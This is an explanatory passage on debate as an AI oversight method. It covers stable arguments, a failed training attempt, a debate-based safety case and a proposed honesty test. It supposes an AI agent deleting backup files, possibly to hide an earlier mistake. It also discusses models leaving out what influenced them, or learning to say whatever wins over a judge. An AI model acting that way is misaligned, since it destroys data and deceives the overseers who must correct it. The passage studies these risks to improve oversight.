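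Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average, using about as much computation as the prover. But some sound arguments also lose. Suppose a correct argument has 1,000 steps that must all be true, and Bob gives each a probability of 99.9%. If errors are independent, the chance that every step is true is about 37%, and Alice may be unable to show that any one estimate is too low. An honest prover therefore needs a *stable* argument, whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. When no stable argument exists, the judge rejects a true claim, which is usually safer than accepting a false one but makes the method less useful.

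An early version of the main theorem had an error in its definition of stability, which the researchers corrected. The method has also done badly in practice so far. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play the game on reasoning tasks with checkable answers, but the training failed. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's assumptions about the players and how language models learn.

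### When the debate is about a cause

True answers are enough when an overseer wants to know whether a program works or a proof is valid, but sometimes the overseer wants to know why a model did something. Suppose an AI agent deletes a company's backup files. One debater argues that the agent was trying to free up disk space, and the other argues that it was hiding an earlier mistake. Both explanations fit the log, so the judge can only pick the more plausible one. Asking the agent may not help, because models often leave out what influenced them when they explain their actions.

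Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden. To debate why the agent deleted the files, the debaters need something the judge can check, such as an experiment. They could rerun the agent many times with plenty of free disk space, and many times with no earlier mistake to hide. If it deletes the files only when there is a mistake, the second debater has the better case. If either motive alone would have been enough, they will have to remove both at once.

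The judge still needs only evidence that supports the right answer, but here that evidence has to come from tests of what caused the behavior. If neither side can run such tests, the debate mainly rewards the more convincing explanation.

Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater see the other's activations. An opponent could then easily discover deliberate lies, but would still have to convince the judge.

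### Answers that nobody debates

In the original proposal, models debate during training but not afterward, so users would see only a model's opening answer. Whether they can trust it depends on whether the model learned to say what it believes or to say whatever would win a debate in front of the training judge. Like the direct translator and the human simulator, these two policies can do equally well in training. Their answers can differ when a flaw in an answer is too hard to find, or when the judge holds a false belief that no argument would change.

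In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute sketched a *safety case* based on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough to use. As Elasky and colleagues summarize it, debate training helps produce an honest system, provided that debate supplies a trustworthy reward. The sketch also relies on assumptions about convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments. Convergence matters because the theory describes debaters that have already learned to play well, and exploration matters because training can't reward an honest answer that a model never tries. A judge's record of correct verdicts is therefore only one part of the safety case.

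Alice's accuracy held up on math problems that were not in her training data, which is evidence that the benefits of debate extend to new problems of the same kind. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether those benefits extend to subjects without checkable answers, where a judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive ones. They also measured only final answers, so a solution could count as correct even if its reasoning was wrong.

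Researchers could test what a model has learned from debate by training two copies of it with judges that hold different false beliefs. They would leave the subjects of those beliefs out of the training debates and ask about them afterward. Each copy would know which judge it had faced. If each repeated its own judge's mistake, its answers would depend on what the judge would accept. If both gave the true answer, that would be better evidence of honesty than the debates they had won.
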